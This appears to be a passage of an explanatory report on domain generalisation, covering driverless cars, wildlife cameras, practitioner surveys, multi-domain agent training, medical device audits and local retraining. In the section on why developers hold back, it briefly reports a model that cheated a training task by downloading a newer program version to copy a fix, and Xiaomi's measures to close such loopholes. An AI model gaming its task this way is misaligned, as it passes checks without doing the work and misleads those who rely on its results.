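A fairer comparison between human drivers and Waymo's system is how much preparation each needs before driving in a new city. Someone with a licence from Phoenix can drive in Sacramento on the day they arrive, while Waymo first sends people to drive its cars there. Part of this difference is probably a real human advantage, but some of Waymo's preparation may be caution rather than learning. Nobody asks the person from Phoenix to prove that they are safe in Sacramento, whereas a company whose one system drives every car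 has good reason to check first. The human advantage also shrinks when the conditions are new to both, since a driver who has only known Phoenix would also need practice on snow.

### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists face this problem whenever they put a motion-triggered camera in a new place. Many projects sort their photographs in two steps. First, MegaDetector, a free tool originally developed by Microsoft researchers and trained on photographs from many regions, marks animals, people and vehicles. Then a person or a second model identifies each animal's species. SpeciesNet, a free tool Google released in 2025, is designed to do the second step for animals from around the world.

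Detecting animals should transfer to new places better than naming their species. Detection is the same task in Arizona and Tanzania, and anything with legs and fur is a useful training example for both. The species differ between places, and a model cannot correctly name one that is missing from its list. It may also have learned to tell two similar species apart in a region where one of them looks different from how it looks at the new site. Cropping each photograph to the detected animal removes most of the background, so the classifier can rely on it less, but the classifier of Beery and colleagues still made more mistakes at new locations than at familiar ones when it saw only the animal.

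No single accuracy figure applies to every project, because sites differ in camera height, lighting, vegetation and animals. Ecologists have an advantage over hospitals and taxi companies, since the system's mistakes rarely harm anyone and they can check it before relying on it. If someone labels 300 animal photographs from the new site and the detector misses 15, its miss rate is about 5%, give or take 2.5 percentage points. That margin assumes that the photographs are independent. Three hundred photographs of the same bush from one camera would give a far less reliable estimate than ten from each of thirty cameras.

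## How widely multi-domain training has been adopted

Training on many domains has become normal at some developers of AI agents and in much of robotics research. There is little sign that developers routinely use specialised domain generalisation algorithms such as IRM or CORAL, and testing on domains kept out of training is patchy. Developers can adopt any of these three practices without the others.

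### Specialised algorithms

Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who maintained deployed models at companies ranging from banks to developers of driverless cars. When the data changed, these engineers retrained on fresh data instead of using advanced methods for distribution shift. Several replaced a faulty model with an earlier or simpler version. One said that progress usually came from the data, so changing the model shouldn't be the first step.

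Later surveys had similar findings. In *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in use. Out-of-distribution data was picked 17 times, second only to "silent failure", in which a model gives wrong answers without warning. When asked what to do if conditions change and a model starts to perform badly, 21 chose retraining, 17 chose automatic alerts, 16 chose more monitoring and 10 chose replacing the model. These answers are weak evidence about domain generalisation, because the question was about repairing a model already in use, and a developer would use domain generalisation methods such as IRM or CORAL before release.

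Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, partly through open questions. The remedies the paper lists for shifting data are retraining, changes to the data pipeline, new input features and quality checks, with no domain generalisation algorithm among them. The paper does list special training methods for reducing bias between demographic groups, so the survey could record specialised algorithms when participants mentioned them. But two thirds of the participants worked in teams of ten or fewer, and large AI companies may work differently.

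Specialists in medical AI have not settled on a method either. *Recent Advances, Applications, and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health* (2024) reports that participants in a 2023 symposium discussion suggested several techniques but could not agree to recommend one over another. The only point they all agreed on was that practitioners must understand how their training data compare with the population the model will be used on.

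PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, has built-in tools for weight averaging, which ignores domain labels, but none for IRM, Group DRO or CORAL. This also suggests that these three methods are less widely used. Lack of access is not the reason, because developers can get them from the research code for DomainBed and WILDS.

Developers of language models sometimes publish the objective they train with. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes two models trained by reinforcement learning on coding, office work, visual design and cybersecurity. Without its technical corrections, the objective is roughly

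maximise E[ A(o) log π(o | q) ] over π, with q drawn from D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …

where each D is the set of problems for one kind of task, o is the model's attempt at problem q, and A(o) scores the attempt against the model's other attempts at q. This is training on pooled data, with no penalty for differences between domains. Xiaomi does keep track of the kind of task, but it uses this information to keep the mix of tasks steady from one training step to the next.

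Research on specialised methods remains active. Schwonberg and Gottschalk (2025), in *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation*, review more than 40 methods for labelling every pixel of an image, mostly for driving. Schwonberg is affiliated with CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, so at least one carmaker has an interest in this research. The review describes a move away from learning general features from the training domains and towards preserving what a large pretrained model has already learned. Domain generalisation methods for finding objects in images are still scarce, according to Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*.

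This evidence does not prove that companies avoid the algorithms, because a carmaker or medical software company has little reason to publish its training objective, and practitioners may use a method without mentioning it in a survey. But low uptake would not be surprising, because ordinary training on pooled data does well on benchmarks.

### Training on many domains

The best records of training on many domains come from developers of AI agents. The reports *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), from DeepSeek, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, list the tasks used in their models' reinforcement learning.

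| Kind of task | DeepSeek | Xiaomi |
|---|---|---|
| Working on software | 24,667 | 120,000 |
| Searching for information | 50,275 | 150,000 |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Not listed |
| General use of tools | 4,417 | 50,000 |
| Total | 85,267 | 320,000 |

DeepSeek's general tasks come from 1,827 artificial environments, which an AI agent built from web data, much as in Agent-World. For each environment, the agent wrote a simple task, a solution and a program to check answers, then made the task harder in steps. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts. In one example, the model must plan a three-day trip without repeating any city, hotel or restaurant, and the budget for meals depends on the price of the second night's hotel.

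These environments supply only about 5% of DeepSeek's listed tasks, an average of 2.4 tasks each. Most of the training is web search and software work, so the number of environments is an incomplete measure of how varied the training is.

We also cannot compare the two companies' totals directly. Xiaomi describes its 120,000 software tasks as roughly 120,000 environments, although in all of them the model edits files, runs commands and declares that it has finished. Zhang, Kong and colleagues define a new goal in the same world as only a new task. A different software project may count as a new world, but two software projects are much more alike than an online shop and a kitchen.

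Xiaomi also trained its later models with several harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. *MiMo-V2.6* explains that a model trained with only one harness may learn strategies that depend on that harness's peculiarities, much as an agent trained in BabyAI may have come to rely on its list of available actions. The company therefore built small harnesses with interchangeable instructions, tools and ways of managing memory, so that the model would learn to work with harnesses absent from training. This is domain generalisation, although the report does not call it that. The report also mentions "thousands of environments" for office work.

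Other developers build environments in similar ways. Alibaba's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes turning changes to real software projects into tasks and adding bugs for the model to fix. DeepSeek also collects failures that its employees report and recreates the circumstances for training, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Academic groups are building environments on a large scale too. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) reviews many such projects, including one that built its environments from 30,000 software interfaces.

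All the company figures above come from Chinese developers, so they don't show how common the practice is elsewhere. A company may train its model on software, web search and office work simply because customers will use it for those things. Such training is broad, but it adds the customers' tasks to the training data rather than preparing the model for other tasks.

Robotics laboratories have pooled their data because few can collect enough alone. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 types of robot. Octo, an open robot model released in 2024, was trained on about 800,000 of these recordings, and OpenVLA, released the same year, was trained on about 970,000. The OpenVLA team kept only data from single-armed robots with a suitable camera view, so even a model trained on pooled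 data may cover only some of the robot types.

### Testing on held-out domains

Testing on a held-out domain requires no special algorithm. Scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, has a standard function that leaves out one group of data at a time, such as one hospital. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed worked hard to keep several test sets up to date and to cover important groups of users. Using several test sets is more demanding than using one, but those groups may also have been in the training data.

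*DeepSeek-V3.2* states that the model's reinforcement learning did not include the environments and tools used in its tool-use benchmarks, and treats the model's results on them as evidence of generalisation. The claim covers only reinforcement learning, and the model may have learned about some of the same services during pretraining. Outsiders can't check the training data.

Medical devices have better public records, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it clears. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Eric Wu, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the summaries for 130 AI devices from 2015 to 2020. Only 37 of the summaries (28%) reported an evaluation at more than one site, and eight of those evaluations used just two sites.

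Windecker and colleagues used a different measure in a later, larger audit, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). They found a reported clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices, or 56%. That figure can include studies at a single hospital, so it does not show that testing at several sites has become more common.

These audits may undercount the sites where manufacturers test, since public summaries can leave some out. But they may also overestimate testing on new domains, because an evaluation at five hospitals includes no unseen site if the same five supplied the training data.

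Regulators ask for suitable data without prescribing a training method. In 2021, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published non-binding principles for good practice, under which data should represent the intended patients and test data should be independent of training data.

The EU AI Act will make similar expectations law for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Their data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and take account of the place and setting of use, and the systems must be appropriately accurate and robust. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reported that the EU had postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The provisions do not require a domain generalisation algorithm, and their emphasis on the setting of use arguably favours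 collecting data there.

### Why developers hold back

Data from many domains are expensive. Hofmeijer and colleagues, who work at Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, write that large and representative datasets are often too costly or impossible to obtain in specialised fields such as theirs. They cite a study in which adding many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a few real ones improved detection, and making the simulated pictures more varied improved it further. But a detector trained on simulated pictures has to work on real ones, which differ from the simulations.

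Environments for software agents are easier to copy but hard to set up correctly. DeepSeek started with millions of reported problems and fixes from the code-sharing site GitHub and produced tens of thousands of working environments. Xiaomi's automated system successfully set up about 70% of the software projects it tried.

Each environment can also contain loopholes. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a model that was asked to fix an old version of a program but instead downloaded a newer version to copy the fix. Xiaomi deleted leftover solutions, cut off network access and had another AI agent look for ways to cheat, repeating the process until that agent found none. A developer with a thousand environments has to repeat this work for each one.

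Privacy makes multi-domain training harder in medicine, because hospitals can't freely share patient records. *Federated learning* partly avoids this problem. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the changes to the model's weights, which a central computer averages. The hospitals still have to agree on how to label their data, and the shared changes can reveal some information about patients.

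Group DRO, IRM and CORAL also need a label saying which domain each example came from, whereas training on pooled data does not. Web images don't come with domain labels, so someone has to decide what counts as a domain. Hospital records usually name the hospital, but in the pneumonia study, scanners differed between the emergency department and the wards of the same hospital. An algorithm that treated the whole hospital as one domain would have no information about that difference.

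Robustness elsewhere may also cost accuracy at home. In the cow example, grass is right 95% of the time on farm A and 30% on dry farm C, while shape is right 90% of the time on both. If a share p of all photographs comes from farm C and the rest come from farm A, the grass detector's average accuracy is

95(1 − p) + 30p = 95 − 65p

This is below 90 only if p exceeds about 8%. A customer whose photographs nearly all come from farm A would get better results from the less robust detector. However, average accuracy is a poor guide when mistakes are dangerous, because the failures would all affect the few customers with farms like C.

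Training one model on many domains can also lower its accuracy in some of them. On robots with plenty of data, a small model trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection did worse than one trained only on the robot's own data. A much larger model avoided most of this drop.

Xiaomi reports a similar problem with language models, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Its solution in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* is to train a separate specialist for each domain and then teach a single model to imitate them. The single model, or student, writes an answer, and for each word or part of a word y, the specialist for that domain provides the signal

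log( P_specialist(y) / P_student(y) )

If the specialist gives y a probability of 60% and the student gives it 30%, the signal is log 2, or 0.69, and the student becomes more likely to write y. If the specialist gives it 10%, the signal is −1.10, and the student becomes less likely to write it. In Xiaomi's comparison on 12 benchmarks, the final model scored higher than the best available teacher on eight, but 6.3 points lower on a test of difficult web searches. This method uses domain labels to preserve skill in known domains, not to make the model work in new ones.

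Developers who want a specialised algorithm have trouble choosing one. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) point out in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that researchers test object detection methods on different benchmarks and under different assumptions. It is therefore rarely clear why a method works in one setting and fails in another.

### Retraining locally

Many developers can instead collect data in the new place and retrain, which is simpler. If the relation between input and answer has changed, for example because the new hospital defines a disease differently, only local labels can show the change. A model retrained on local data can also use cues that are reliable there, even if they would mislead it elsewhere.

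The engineers who told Shankar and colleagues that they just retrain their models may therefore have chosen sensibly. Epic's sepsis model also did better after training on local records, though that was not the only change.

Retraining can also fit within medical regulation. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA explained how manufacturers can get a plan for future changes approved in advance. They can then retrain a device within the limits of that plan without a new application each time.

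Local retraining depends on someone noticing the problem and having the right answers to train on. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) estimates from a survey of practitioners that teams monitor fewer than 40% of their models in use. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adds that correct answers are often missing or late, so teams watch for changes in the inputs instead. Such a change doesn't show how much accuracy has suffered, and it may come from a fault in the data rather than a change in the population. For example, if a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the team needs to convert the units rather than retrain the model.

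The first data from a new site can also be misleading. *Addressing distributional shifts in operations management* (2023) studied predictions of how long a manufacturer would take to complete customised orders after conditions changed. One month after the change, the only new orders with known completion times were those that had taken less than a month. Retraining on these orders gave prediction errors between 33.4 and 47.3 in four comparisons, and fine-tuning an existing network gave errors between 48.5 and 50.4. An adversarial method based on the same idea as DANN had errors of about 24. The retrained and fine-tuned models probably did worse because they had learned from quick orders only. The result favours domain adaptation over simple retraining when local labels are few and unrepresentative, but it comes from one manufacturing problem and was reported by the developers of the adversarial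 method.

Small sites may never have enough data of their own. If 1% of a hospital's emergency patients develop sepsis, the hospital needs records of about 20,000 visits to get 200 cases. Some systems also have to work before any local data exist.

Developers can train a model on many domains first and then retrain it locally. Broader training reduced the need for new examples in the image models of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. If training at many hospitals likewise reduces the number of local records a model needs, small hospitals would benefit most.
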